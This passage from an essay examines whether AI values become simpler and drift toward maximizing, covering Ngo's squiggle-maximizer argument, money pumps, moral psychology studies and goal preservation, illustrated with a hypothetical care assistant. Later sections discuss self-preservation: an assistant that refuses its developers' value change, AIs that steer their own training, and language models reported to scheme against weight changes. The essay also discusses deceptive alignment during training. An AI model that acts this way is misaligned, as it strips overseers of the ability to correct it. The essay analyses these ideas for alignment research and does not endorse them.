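- Taste. Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, traced his pursuit of general principles to "my wish to be whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao objects that it would be wrongly self-assertive to condemn other people on the basis of a preference they don't share, for example for refusing to kill one person to save five.

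Zhao objects to using taste as a basis for judging others, and the objection seems at least as strong against using it to decide how to act toward them. If the care assistant adopted the wellbeing principle because it liked short principles, it would be lying to Marta's anxious copy partly to satisfy that preference. Zhao admits that the list of substitutes is incomplete. Even if there are no moral facts, Zhao expects people to repair some local inconsistencies ("We might want a straighter intersection here or there") but not to redraw the street plan for the whole city.

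### Who treats harm as the only test

If simplifying is partly a custom, some groups should do it more than others. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) compared two social classes in each of three cities: Recife in Brazil's poorer northeast, Porto Alegre in its wealthier south, and Philadelphia. They interviewed 180 adults aged 19 to 26 and 180 children aged 10 to 12. The higher-class adults were university students.

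The researchers wrote five stories for the adults about acts chosen to offend people without harming anyone. A woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy.

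After each story, the interviewers asked participants whether seeing the act would bother them, whether anyone should stop or punish the person who did it, and whether a country where people often did this had a bad custom. The table gives the average percentage of stories to which each group of 30 adults answered yes.

| Adults | Would bother them | Stop or punish | Bad custom anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
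| Recife, lower class | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, higher class | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 65 | 19 | 14 |

Haidt later summarized the result as showing much more variation between classes than between countries. Averaging the last column gives a gap of about 43 percentage points between the classes and about 9 between Brazil and the United States.

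The stories bothered the Philadelphia students more often than they bothered any other group except the students' lower-class neighbors, yet the students condemned the acts least. They apparently set their reactions aside because nobody was hurt. The story about the broken promise resembles Ross's case of two men dying alone, in which breaking a promise weakens nobody's trust. Only 20 percent of the Philadelphia students thought that a country where people broke such promises had a bad custom, compared with 87 percent of lower-class adults in Recife.

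Differences in perceived harm don't explain these results. When the researchers counted only the answers of people who called an act both harmless and bothersome, the Philadelphia students wanted to stop or punish it in 16 percent of cases, while lower-class adults in the same city wanted to in 78 percent.

The students behaved as Ngo's account would predict of people who had systematized their morals around harm. But the researchers never observed anyone's values changing, and the students may have grown up with this outlook. They may also have had a separate value, such as freedom to do as one likes in private. The groups differed in race, religion and schooling as well as class, and in Philadelphia the interviewers found one group on a university walkway and the other outside a McDonald's. The study shows that judging acts mainly by harm is far from universal, but not whether longer reflection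 would lead the other groups to judge that way.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Philosophers have far more practice at reflecting on principles than most people. If that practice led them to principles they had good reason to hold, trivial changes in how cases are presented should not affect which principles they endorse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with familiar cases such as the runaway trolley. Professional philosophers were about as sensitive to the order of the cases as two comparison groups.

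Participants who read about the footbridge first were more likely to judge pushing a man off it morally equivalent to diverting the trolley. The order also affected whether philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Someone who judges the two cases equivalent has less need for this doctrine, and rejecting it leaves a simpler theory, with one fewer distinction. The order of the cases therefore influenced how simple a morality some philosophers endorsed, at least while they were answering the questionnaire.

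Among philosophers, the effects on principles appeared for double effect and moral luck, but not for the distinction between acting and failing to act. The moral luck principle concerned questions such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers considered this part of their evidence tentative.

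Schwitzgebel and Cushman then repeated the test under conditions that should have helped the philosophers. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from departments they had not contacted before. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider other versions of it and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect of order. Other researchers have found that philosophers are about as prone as other people to judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching it, although the two groups' biases ran in different directions.

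Some philosophers had hoped that their training would protect them from the inconsistencies found in ordinary people. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defense. These studies weaken it for the cases they cover. They also make Dai's suggestion about order more plausible, though adopting a moral philosophy takes much longer than filling in a survey. Philosophers with similar training still disagree about how simple a moral theory should be. Utilitarians and Kantians each defend a single basic principle, followers of Ross defend several, and particularists doubt that any neat principles hold.

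### What an agent cannot refuse

Another reader asked Ngo why an agent should worry about conflicts among its values when it could act on whichever feeling was stronger at the time. People often do this. But an agent needs some consistency whether or not it values consistency, because it can't carry out a contradictory plan. Carlsmith gives the example of deciding both to buy a suit and not to buy it. Likewise, the care assistant cannot both operate on Marta and leave her body alone.

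Circular preferences are different, because an agent can have them and act on them. They can arise from values that are each reasonable. Suppose the care assistant must choose among three plans for a patient and compares them on three of its values.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | best | middle | worst |
| Pain relief | worst | best | middle |
| Respect for refusals | middle | worst | best |

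Say that it prefers whichever of two plans does better on at least two values. It then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Suppose it starts with plan X and a budget of $300, and will pay $10 to switch to a plan it prefers. A supplier can exploit it as follows:

1. The assistant pays $10 to replace X with Z.
2. It pays $10 to replace Z with Y.
3. It pays $10 to replace Y with X, and is back where it started with $270.

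After ten rounds, the agent has plan X and has lost all its money. An agent can fall into a money pump like this even if it has no interest in elegant theories.

Circular preferences also cause trouble when nobody is charging for trades. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. This person must choose between a lottery with an even chance of an apple or a pear and one with an even chance of an orange or a grape. The first looks better when apples are compared with oranges and pears with grapes, but the second looks better when grapes are compared with apples and oranges with pears. The person seems to have equally good grounds for choosing each lottery over the other.

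### Avoiding the loss without simplifying

The care assistant can stop the pump and keep all three values by giving each a fixed weight. Suppose a plan scores 3 points for ranking first on a value, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| Weights on honesty, pain relief and refusals | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

With the weights in the top row, the assistant keeps plan X and refuses every offer. With those in the bottom row, it pays once or twice to reach plan Y and stays there. Either way, it ends with a plan it prefers to the others, and it still cares about honesty, pain and refusals for their own sakes. The same method would work with 200 values, so the assistant doesn't need fewer values to stop the pump.

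The assistant may not even need a complete ranking. Suppose it cannot say whether plan X or plan Y is better, even when $10 is added to either one. Its preferences are then incomplete, because if it found the plans equally good, the $10 would break the tie. An assistant with incomplete preferences can lose money if it is careless. It might trade plan X and $10 for plan Y, then trade plan Y for plan X alone. It considers neither trade worse than not trading, but it ends up $10 poorer.

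A simple rule prevents this: the assistant never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up. It gave up plan X with $10, so it must refuse plan X without the $10 and keep plan Y. The rule requires the assistant to remember its past choices, and two assistants with the same values may end up with different plans because they received different offers. But neither loses money for nothing or has to decide how much honesty is worth in units of pain relief.

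An agent with circular preferences can also protect itself to some extent without changing them. Carlsmith imagines one that foresees the whole series of offers, picks the option it would choose from the full set, and sticks to it. Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, objects that it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against one's later preferences, but Carlsmith is not persuaded. The strategy works less well for an agent that doesn't know what offers are coming. Carlsmith's imagined agent estimates what it might lose as a result and judges this small compared with accepting a moral conclusion it finds horrible.

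### What money pumps leave undecided

Carlsmith argues that an agent gives something up when it becomes consistent, because it really had each of the preferences in the circle and has to act against one of them to break it. He disagrees with advocates of consistency who sometimes describe it as free money, on the grounds that the agent only has to stop wasting its budget. An assistant that stays with plan X gives up its preference for Z over X, which rested on pain relief and respect for refusals, and it may care more about those than about $300. The assistant could also become any of many consistent agents, all of which would be glad to keep the $300, so the money gives it no reason to choose one over another. For example, the two rows of weights above protect it equally well from the supplier but favor different plans.

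The assistant might try to choose the weights it would want after ideal reflection. Carlsmith doubts that this removes the need to choose. People who appeal to ideal reflection tend to assume that the agent already has a consistent set of hidden preferences that only needs working out. If there are no moral facts, and the right values are those an agent reaches at the end of its reflection, then an agent whose reflection led it to maximize bricks would be right to do so. Anyone who calls this bad reflection needs a standard for good reflection. An assistant that values simplicity and one that values its old judgments would choose different standards, just as different weights on systematicity and faithfulness led to different results in Beisbart and colleagues' model.

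The assistant does need some way to settle conflicts, because it has to respond when Marta's anxious copy asks about the other, even if only by declining to answer. Acting on whichever value feels stronger would be enough. But if it resembles the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, its answer may depend on which case it thought about last, and it may want a steadier method. The wellbeing principle would be steadier, but so would fixed weights or a record of how it decided similar cases, and with either of the last two it could still value honesty for its own sake.

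## The 2024 argument that simplification ends in maximizing

An agent can avoid money pumps and settle conflicts among its values without simplifying any of them. It might still simplify them if becoming more intelligent means storing everything, including goals, more compactly. Ngo explored this possibility in *A Simple Case for Extreme Inner Misalignment* (2024), which takes the 2023 account of value systematization much further. He was trying to restate Yudkowsky's ideas in terms that made sense to him, and did not claim that he endorsed the argument or that Yudkowsky would.

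Inner misalignment means that an AI develops goals other than the ones its developers tried to give it. People often describe the paperclip maximizer as an AI that somebody told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky says that he originally meant an AI that developed a goal of its own, which was to make tiny molecules that happened to be shaped like paperclips. He now calls such patterns squiggles. Ngo's case for expecting squiggle maximizers runs as follows:

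1. As AIs become more intelligent, their representations become more compressed.
2. The simplest goals are highly decomposable and broadly scoped, so they resemble squiggle maximization.
3. The goals of increasingly intelligent AIs therefore converge on squiggle maximization, unless something stops the process.

### Intelligence as compression

Ngo described intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and use them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can remember the cat and a few unusual details and forget the rest. Compression programs shrink files in roughly the same way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter is the best-known advocate of the view that intelligence is about compression, and he created a prize for compressing text. Ngo thought that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, had vindicated Hutter.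 Ngo left open whether future AIs would compress what they know through training, through reasoning or by some method not yet invented.

An AI has to represent its goals somehow, so Ngo assumed that it would compress them along with its other representations. One commenter replied that it isn't intelligent to simplify a representation if the simpler version works less well, and that an advanced AI would have plenty of storage.

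Another commenter gave the example of an image network, which compresses a picture of a dog by reducing thousands of pixels to a few active features, such as "dog". Ngo answered that the representation of a dog should include whatever the network needs to use the concept, such as fur, noses and barking, since otherwise every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. The commenter replied that this makes "dog" a fairly complex representation, even though recognizing dogs takes intelligence and so should involve compression. To the commenter, Ngo seemed to be using "compressed" in two senses. A network compresses a picture if a few active features capture what matters in it, while a goal is simple if the whole rule for scoring outcomes is short. But a network may need an enormous number of parameters to reduce any picture to a few features, so compressing pictures this way could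 make the rule longer.

### Goals that add up

A goal is linearly decomposable if an agent can evaluate it by scoring many separate parts and adding the scores. Such goals tend to be simpler because the agent doesn't have to consider how the parts interact. Ngo listed four kinds of decomposability, shown here with examples of goals that lack each kind.

| Decomposable over | What the agent adds up | A goal that does not fit |
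|---|---|---|
| Time | Scores for separate moments | A life that gets better as it goes on |
| Space | Scores for separate regions | Freedom or justice, which a tiny speck of matter cannot contain |
| Possible worlds | Scores for possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities | Giving two patients a fair chance at one organ, if the fairness matters apart from who gets it |
| Features | A fixed number of points for each unit of each good | Matching pairs of shoes, since a left shoe is little use alone |

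An agent that maximizes expected utility adds up scores across possible worlds, weighted by probability. A reader pointed out that an agent that dislikes risk can usually do this too, though Ngo had suggested it might not. Suppose an agent scores *x* dollars at √*x*. A certain $100 scores 10, while an even chance of $225 or nothing scores 7.5. The agent refuses the gamble just by adding up weighted scores, even though the gamble pays $112.50 on average. Some rival theories do reject this kind of sum. The philosopher Lara Buchak's, for example, lets an agent care about risk separately.

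Decomposability over space is meant to explain why squiggles would be small. If each region gets its own score, the simplest goals will be about very small regions, because larger ones have more internal structure to describe. The commenter who raised the dog example expected the opposite, because the most useful features in an image network are in the later layers and describe large parts of a picture. An AI might therefore come to care about large structures too.

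Ngo's argument also required the goal to be broad. An AI with the goal "Increase the number of squiggles in this room as much as possible" would soon fill the room, so it would gain little from controlling more resources. But it would need to know exactly what counts as part of the room, including whether doorways and cupboards do. Ngo thought it might be simpler to borrow a boundary from physics, such as "in our lightcone", the region of space and time that light from here can reach. The goal would then become much broader as a side effect of becoming simpler. This is plausible for an agent whose ontology starts from physics, but a care assistant that has dealt with rooms every day may find "this room" much easier to represent than a lightcone.

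In an earlier draft, Ngo relied on goals whose scores have no upper limit. The researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that such goals violate constraints on rationality. For example, an agent with such a goal would give up any finite score for a ticket to a lottery that pays 2 points with probability 1/2, 4 points with probability 1/4, 8 points with probability 1/8 and so on, because each prize adds 1 to the expected score and there is no last prize. But a limit on the score would not make a squiggle maximizer stop. If *n* squiggles score *n*/(*n* + 1), the score never reaches 1, but each additional squiggle still raises it.

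### How training might fail to prevent it

Developers would presumably give an AI less reward for making squiggles than for helping people. Ngo answered that an AI that knows it is in training may be deceptively aligned, and behave well whatever its goals are. Its reward would then depend little on whether those goals were good or bad. Any pressure toward simple representations would still affect the goals, and could make them worse without changing the AI's behavior.

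This could happen even to an AI that started with good goals, and value systematization is one way in which it might happen. Ngo compared the process to three versions of utilitarianism, which disagree about what welfare is:

- Objective list utilitarians count many things as part of a good life, such as friendship and knowledge. They preserve the most of what people already value, but their theory has to specify each item.
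- Preference utilitarians count whatever people want. They no longer need the list, but must treat an apparently meaningless preference like any other, and they still have to define a preference.
- Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure and pain.

Extreme hedonic utilitarians don't care whether pleasure occurs in human minds. They talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Ngo argued that this goal will be a kind of squiggle maximization once someone discovers which small brain circuits produce pleasure best. A squiggle-maximizing AI would have much the same motives as these utilitarians, except that nobody else would value what it made. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* points out that maximizing pleasure is not the same as maximizing the number of happy lives.

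Commenters objected that very few philosophers want to maximize hedonium, and that those who say they do may still raise families and listen to complicated music. Ngo agreed that most hedonic utilitarians are not fully committed, but found it striking that they cared about hedonium at all. He also said that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism correlates strongly with intelligence, which he found somewhat worrying, but he gave no data. A reader replied that humans differ too little in intelligence for this to tell us about much smarter minds, and asked whether chimpanzees are more utilitarian than ants. The existence of hedonic utilitarians does show that a reflective mind can reach a goal of this kind, but it gives little reason to think that most will.

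### Yudkowsky's own estimate

Yudkowsky responded in the comments that his concern was that the results would be worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective on value", and that the squiggles did not have to be small or simple. In his view, an AI that built giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system, would be just as bad.

He did think that small objects were more likely than chance would suggest. Many goals give one point for each object of some kind, and an AI can make more objects if each is as small as the definition allows. With a ton of metal, it could make 100 clocks weighing ten kilograms each or a million weighing one gram each. This reason doesn't depend on which goals are easiest to represent.

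Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question and guessed odds of 1 to 3, or one in four. He added that this didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. With an error of two orders of magnitude in the odds, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 97 percent, so we learn very little from the estimate.

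Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be shocked if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and the AI might keep a significant share of them when it reflected, though he thought it much less likely that the AI would keep them. Alternatively, random details of the AI's first attempt at reflection might become permanent. His fear of misaligned AI therefore doesn't depend on its goals becoming simple.

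### The same goal in fewer words

The commenter sunwillrise argued that Ngo had confused a shorter description of a goal with a simpler goal. Suppose an AI choosing a number from 1 to 10 has the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It then becomes more intelligent, learns the concept of evenness, and represents the goal as "pick an even number". The new description is shorter because the AI's ontology has improved, but the goal is the same, since the AI accepts exactly the same numbers.

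More generally, sunwillrise suggested translating an AI's new goal back into its old ontology to test whether its goal has changed. If the result is roughly the goal the AI started with, the AI has only reinterpreted it. An AI could compress all its goals in this way without coming to prefer goals that look simple to humans, such as making squiggles.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because compression normally preserves what it compresses. One reader made this point, and another replied that a compressor preserves past data but constrains future data much less. If the numbers now run to 20, an AI that still uses the original list will reject 12, while one that has adopted "pick an even number" will accept it. Translating the new goal back would not have revealed this difference, since the old ontology had no number 12. A shorter description can therefore change what an agent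 does in new situations, even if it changes nothing in familiar ones. But the AI in this example still doesn't maximize anything, because it stops after picking one even number.

Ngo replied that some goals cannot be translated into a new ontology. Someone who believes the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. Someone who knows the earth is round can represent this goal only by imagining a world where the laws of physics are different, every photograph from space is fake and governments are hiding the truth. Ngo expected an agent to avoid this complicated version and adapt the goal to something simple in its new ontology. It might decide to go into space, reach the poles or extend the frontiers of exploration.

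The same thing could happen less dramatically when a concept becomes messy. An agent that values air may first think of it as a basic substance, then learn that it is about 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and 0.93 percent argon. It now has to decide whether a slightly different mixture is air, and whether the usual mixture still counts at a very different pressure. Ngo suggested that the agent might come to value gas in general instead, until it moved to another ontology in which "gas" was messy too.

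In reply, sunwillrise accepted that several old goals might turn into the same new one, but still expected the new goal, translated back, to differ only slightly from the old. The air example suggests that the size of the difference depends on why the agent wanted air. If it wanted air for patients to breathe, it could settle the unclear cases by asking which mixtures keep them alive, and would reject chlorine even though it is a gas. The resulting goal would be more complicated than "gas" but closer to the original. An agent that chose the simplest new goal, regardless of why it held the old one, would drift as Ngo described.

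Another commenter questioned whether intelligence makes a mind's goals simpler overall. A smarter animal may represent any given thing more compactly, but it also represents more things. A dog has more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and the mathematician Terence Tao has goals about theorems that most people can't understand. Likewise, sunwillrise asked whether Ngo's moral goals had become simpler since childhood, and said that sunwillrise's own had "definitely not", because growing wiser had brought a deeper appreciation of their details. These observations count against a steady trend toward simpler goals, but they concern minds no smarter than a human's, so they can't rule out a reversal at higher levels of intelligence.

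### From simplicity to systematicity

Ngo conceded part of this in a follow-up post. Knowledge is hard to use when a mind compresses it too heavily. In theory, a physicist could derive all of chemistry from the Standard Model, the theory of fundamental particles, but nobody would do this to find out whether a substance dissolves in water. Even a superintelligence would save time by storing the answer.

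His new example was a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about the park's animals and then learns about evolution. The ranger could now forget many of the facts and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is more convenient. Suppose the ranger knows 500 facts that take 20 bits each, the theory takes 300 bits, and 400 of the facts follow from it. Forgetting those 400 would reduce the total from 10,000 bits to 2,300. If the ranger keeps them, learning something important has increased the total to 10,300.

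The theory organizes the ranger's knowledge by grouping many kinds of behavior into categories, such as helping relatives, and it helps predict how a species new to the park will behave. Ngo called this property systematicity. A mind is systematic to the extent that its representations form a hierarchy in which the lower ones could be derived from a few simple ones at the top. He compared a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs. He replaced his claim about compression with the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic, which he admitted he could not justify rigorously.

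The change answers the complaint about storage, but it affects values differently from facts. When the ranger learns that a bird's warning call fits a theory about relatives, the call is still a fact. If the care assistant derives "do not lie to patients" from the wellbeing principle, it may keep the rule for everyday use but stop caring about honesty for its own sake. The assistant could therefore store as many rules as before but decide hard cases by the principle alone.

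Ngo gave two reasons why goals would become systematic along with beliefs. The first is that the difference between them is unclear, since wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. The second, practical reason is that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently, and one that pursues its goals hard will keep discovering cases that its categories do not cover. It can settle each case arbitrarily, which will make its concepts extremely complicated, or look for a principle, which systematizes its goals. But an agent can also resolve conflicts by giving its goals fixed weights, and settle new cases by comparing them with old ones, so neither problem forces it to adopt a single principle. Ngo remained doubtful that AIs would become squiggle maximizers, partly because they might protect the goals they already had.

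### Three simple goals and three ways to spend a budget

Even if an AI ends up with very simple goals, its behavior still depends on how it scores outcomes. Suppose three agents can buy goods *a*, *b* and *c*, and one unit of any good costs one unit of budget.

| The agent's goal | With a budget of 300 | With a budget of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize √*a* + √*b* + √*c* | 100 of each | 1,000 of each |
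| Maximize *a* + 0.9*b* + 0.8*c* | 300 of *a* | 3,000 of *a* |
| Have 100 units of *a* | 100 of *a*, with 200 unspent | 100 of *a*, with 2,900 unspent |

The square-root agent splits any budget equally because each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. If it spent all 300 on *a*, it would score about 17.3, but with 100 of each good it scores 30. For the agent with fixed rates, swapping a unit of *a* for a unit of *b* always loses 1 point and gains only 0.9, so it never buys *b*. The agent that wants 100 units stops once it has them if it accepts a plan that will probably work. If it instead maximized its chance of having 100 units, it might keep buying spares.

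All three goals are short, so simplicity alone doesn't determine whether an agent spends everything on one good or stops early. Two of the agents maximize a sum of separate scores, but only one of them neglects *b* and *c*. *Separability*, a chapter on decision theory, discusses when an agent's values amount to adding up pros and cons. The square-root agent's values do, but it neglects nothing because each additional unit of a good adds fewer points than the last. Ngo's decomposability over features requires a fixed number of points per unit.

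*A fungibility theorem* argues that there is good reason to combine conflicting desires linearly, adding them at fixed rates, and not to split donations among charities. An agent can follow the advice about desires and still buy a mixture of *a*, *b* and *c*, because the quantities it adds could be √*a*, √*b* and √*c*. The advice about charities works best for small donors. Suppose three charities have 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 units of money, and a donor scores each charity's total by its square root. A donor with 90 units should give it all to the poorest charity, since the donation is too small to close the gap. A donor with 30,000 units should give them 12,000, 10,000 and 8,000 respectively, which brings each to 22,000. A very powerful AI would be like the large donor.

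But an agent can have several goals that are easy to satisfy and still spend nearly all its resources on another. For example, an agent might get one point for each of the first 100 units of *a* and of *b*, and a hundredth of a point for each unit of *c*, without limit. If it can buy 200 units in total, it buys no *c*. If it can buy 3,000, it buys 2,800 of *c*, and if it can buy 3 million, all but 200 are *c*. Someone who tested this agent on a small budget might never learn that it cared about *c*. Ngo made a related point when a reader assumed that his argument was about AIs with a single goal. He said it was enough for some of an AI's goals to involve filling the universe with squiggles.

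A mixture of goals also protects only what those goals include. The square-root agent divides its resources fairly among *a*, *b* and *c*, and leaves nothing for people if their welfare isn't one of the three. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with sixteen things would wipe out humanity just as one that wanted a single thing would.

### Whether an extrapolating agent avoids extremes

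An extrapolating agent seems to avoid this route to maximizing because it does not replace its values with a simpler one. But Armstrong holds that an agent that optimizes hard will search the unusual cases its goals cover, where its concepts are least reliable. He worries that an agent that has extended a concept badly could also reach an extreme outcome. Ngo used the same observation about hard optimization to argue that agents need principles.

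Suppose the care assistant values relieving pain on a ward with 20 patients, three of whom are in pain. It could try to lower the number of patients in pain or raise the number without pain. On a full ward these goals are equivalent, because the two numbers always add up to 20. They differ once the hospital can copy minds. If the assistant runs 1,000 copies of a comfortable patient, there are 1,017 patients without pain, but the original three are still suffering. An assistant that maximized this number would prefer making copies to treating the three, and would always want more computers. Minimizing the number of patients in pain has a different problem, because switching off a copy that is in pain also lowers that number.

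Both readings match every verdict the assistant learned on the ordinary ward, so both satisfy Armstrong's condition that an extended goal must match the old one wherever the old one applied. They are also about equally simple. If the assistant notices that their verdicts now differ, it can treat the three patients, which both readings support, or ask the staff.

Researchers disagree about how often a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. Two ways of scoring outcomes can agree closely over the options an agent normally considers but diverge when it searches far beyond them. Yudkowsky has suggested that if someone started with an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and made small changes to it, an AI that pursued the result would soon produce very little of value. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out that his examples involve quite specific kinds of small change. Some errors are harmless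 even when an agent searches hard, such as if the assistant wrongly counted a mild itch as pain and wasted some ointment.

The two routes to an extreme outcome rest on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Simplification | Bad extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever makes beliefs simpler also changes what the agent wants | needed | not needed |
| The agent gives up values it already had | needed | not needed |
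| The simplest goals are broad and reward more of something without limit | needed | not needed |
| The agent extends a concept wrongly and does not correct it | not needed | needed |
| The wrong reading scores something terrible very highly | not needed | needed |
| The agent searches hard for the highest-scoring option and can carry it out | needed | needed |

Bad extrapolation requires a kind of mistake that existing systems already make, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, rather than a general law about how intelligent minds develop. The mistake must also concern something important and survive oversight. It would tend to produce distorted versions of things people recognize, such as endless comfortable copies of one patient, rather than meaningless molecular squiggles. On Yudkowsky's test, these outcomes could be better than squiggles, since a comfortable copy may have a life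 worth living.

The last assumption in the table matters for both routes, and developers may be able to influence it. An assistant that looks for an acceptable plan among familiar ones is unlikely to discover that copying patients raises its score. Carlsmith thinks that AIs with alien motivations might still be safe, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on those motivations to keep smarter-than-human AIs from taking opportunities for power. Such AIs are also the most able to find and use the strange options that weaker systems miss.

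## What might keep an agent's values from collapsing into one

Ngo considered two principled reasons why an AI's goals might stay complicated. The first was that people might prevent the collapse with tools such as interpretability, which lets researchers examine what happens inside a network. But many people who fear squiggle maximizers doubt that such tools will keep working on AIs much smarter than humans. The second was that AIs might prevent it themselves, because changing their goals would harm the goals they already have.

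### Judging a change by present values

The philosopher Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Ngo notes that one of these is to keep their final goals unchanged.

Suppose the care assistant's developers offer to replace its four values with the wellbeing principle, which would let it decide faster. The assistant scores each of its present values from 0 to 10 on how well it expects that value to do (the scores are invented).

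| | Honesty | Pain relief | Refusals | Promises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its four values | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 30 |
| Adopts the wellbeing principle | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 22 |

The assistant refuses, even though the faster version would relieve more pain. If it had already adopted the principle, it would judge a return to the old values by wellbeing alone, and would probably refuse that too. Ngo expected AIs to give up some intelligence and capability to avoid changes like this. He called this expectation only an intuition, and thought it was mainly an argument against squiggle maximization. An AI whose original goal was power would protect that goal just as firmly.

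An agent that checks each change against its values at the time can still drift a long way. Suppose each hard case leads the assistant to give honesty 5 percent less weight, and it considers each change too small to resist. After 50 such cases, honesty has about 8 percent of its original weight (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The assistant could prevent this by comparing every change with the values it started with, as the faithfulness score does in Beisbart and colleagues' model, but it would then also keep its early mistakes.

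Training poses a further difficulty, because gradient descent adjusts a network whether or not the change suits the model's goals. In *Coalitional agency*, the 2024 post that followed, Ngo replies that AIs may come to influence their own training. They might write or select the data, persuade people to train them differently, or choose what to try during training so that reward reinforces only what they want to keep. Developers have good reason to block all of these methods, since they could also preserve a bad goal. If developers succeed, goal preservation will do little to stop training from simplifying a model's values.

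Some language models have schemed to prevent changes to their weights. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a December 2024 post, asks whether almost any mind would do this once it was smart enough, or whether the models are imitating what people have predicted about AI. If the models are imitating predictions, different predictions might produce AIs that guard their goals less.

To preserve a goal, an agent must also keep thinking in the same concepts. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get to heaven, and who then concludes that souls, heaven and hell do not exist. Like the goal of reaching the edge of a flat earth, this goal no longer makes sense, so Ngo would drop it or adapt it, for instance into the goal of avoiding torture while alive. That adaptation keeps the fear of suffering but loses the hope of heaven, which another believer might have kept. An extrapolating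 agent that wants to preserve its goals has a reason to look for the closest adaptation, but it still needs a way to decide which one is closest. A systematizing agent will accept a more distant adaptation if it is simpler.

### Protecting goals that people would not choose

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that AIs will judge changes by their present preferences, but they are gloomier about the result. They argue that an AI that starts with alien preferences will very likely end with alien preferences. They compare this with human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. People who reflect on their lives do not decide to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. They would rather love a few children, and they use that preference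 to decide what kind of people to become.

An AI that keeps making bad predictions has a reason to fix them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall, it will conclude on reflection that wanting this leads to more such cheesecakes, so it has no reason of its own to consider the goal a defect.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect every early value to survive. Curiosity, for example, is a rough substitute for calculating how useful a piece of information would be. An AI that can do the calculation may remove its curiosity unless, like people, it has grown fond of being curious. Doing so would simplify its values without violating any preference it has about what they should be. They expect kindness to be at similar risk, even if developers manage to instill some. Small differences in an AI's early thoughts could also have large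 effects later, just as some people trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had at age six.

This shows that goal preservation protects only what an agent wants to keep, but gives little reason to expect the agent to end up with a single goal. The same supplement describes people who at first drive to a store only to buy groceries, but after a hundred trips have come to value the route for its own sake. Whether an AI becomes attached to its curiosity or discards it depends on how its mind works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from comparisons with humans and imagined AIs, without evidence from existing systems.

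### An agent that asks what its goals are

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, worries about an agent that does not know what it is trying to protect. In 2025 Herd imagined a successor to today's language models that is helpful, harmless and honest, works on long tasks and remembers some of its conclusions. It might reach new goals as follows:

1. It finishes part of a task and asks what that part was for, which helps it stay on track.
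2. It works its way up to the user's request and asks why it follows such requests.
3. It finds no precise answer, because its goals are only implicit in its network's weights.
4. It reasons about what its goals would imply in situations far outside its training, such as running the world.
5. It reaches a conclusion, remembers it, and acts on it from then on.

Herd grants that an agent gains nothing by questioning a goal if it only ends up pursuing a different one. But an agent that misunderstands its goal is likely to fail at it, so it has a reason to find out what the goal is. Training on long tasks discourages a model from switching goals partway, but Herd expects it to be only just strong enough to prevent switching during training. Once the model stops switching, there are no more failures to penalize, and a stronger reason to switch after release could overcome what it has learned.

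The agent might reach a benign conclusion, such as that it should be helpful in the way its creators intended. It might instead decide that being harmless means forcing people to stay safe. Or it might notice that it has many small, context-specific goals and combine them into one, which would be value systematization. Only some of Herd's possibilities involve simpler goals, so the argument better supports the claim that an agent's values may change unpredictably than the claim that they tend to become simpler.

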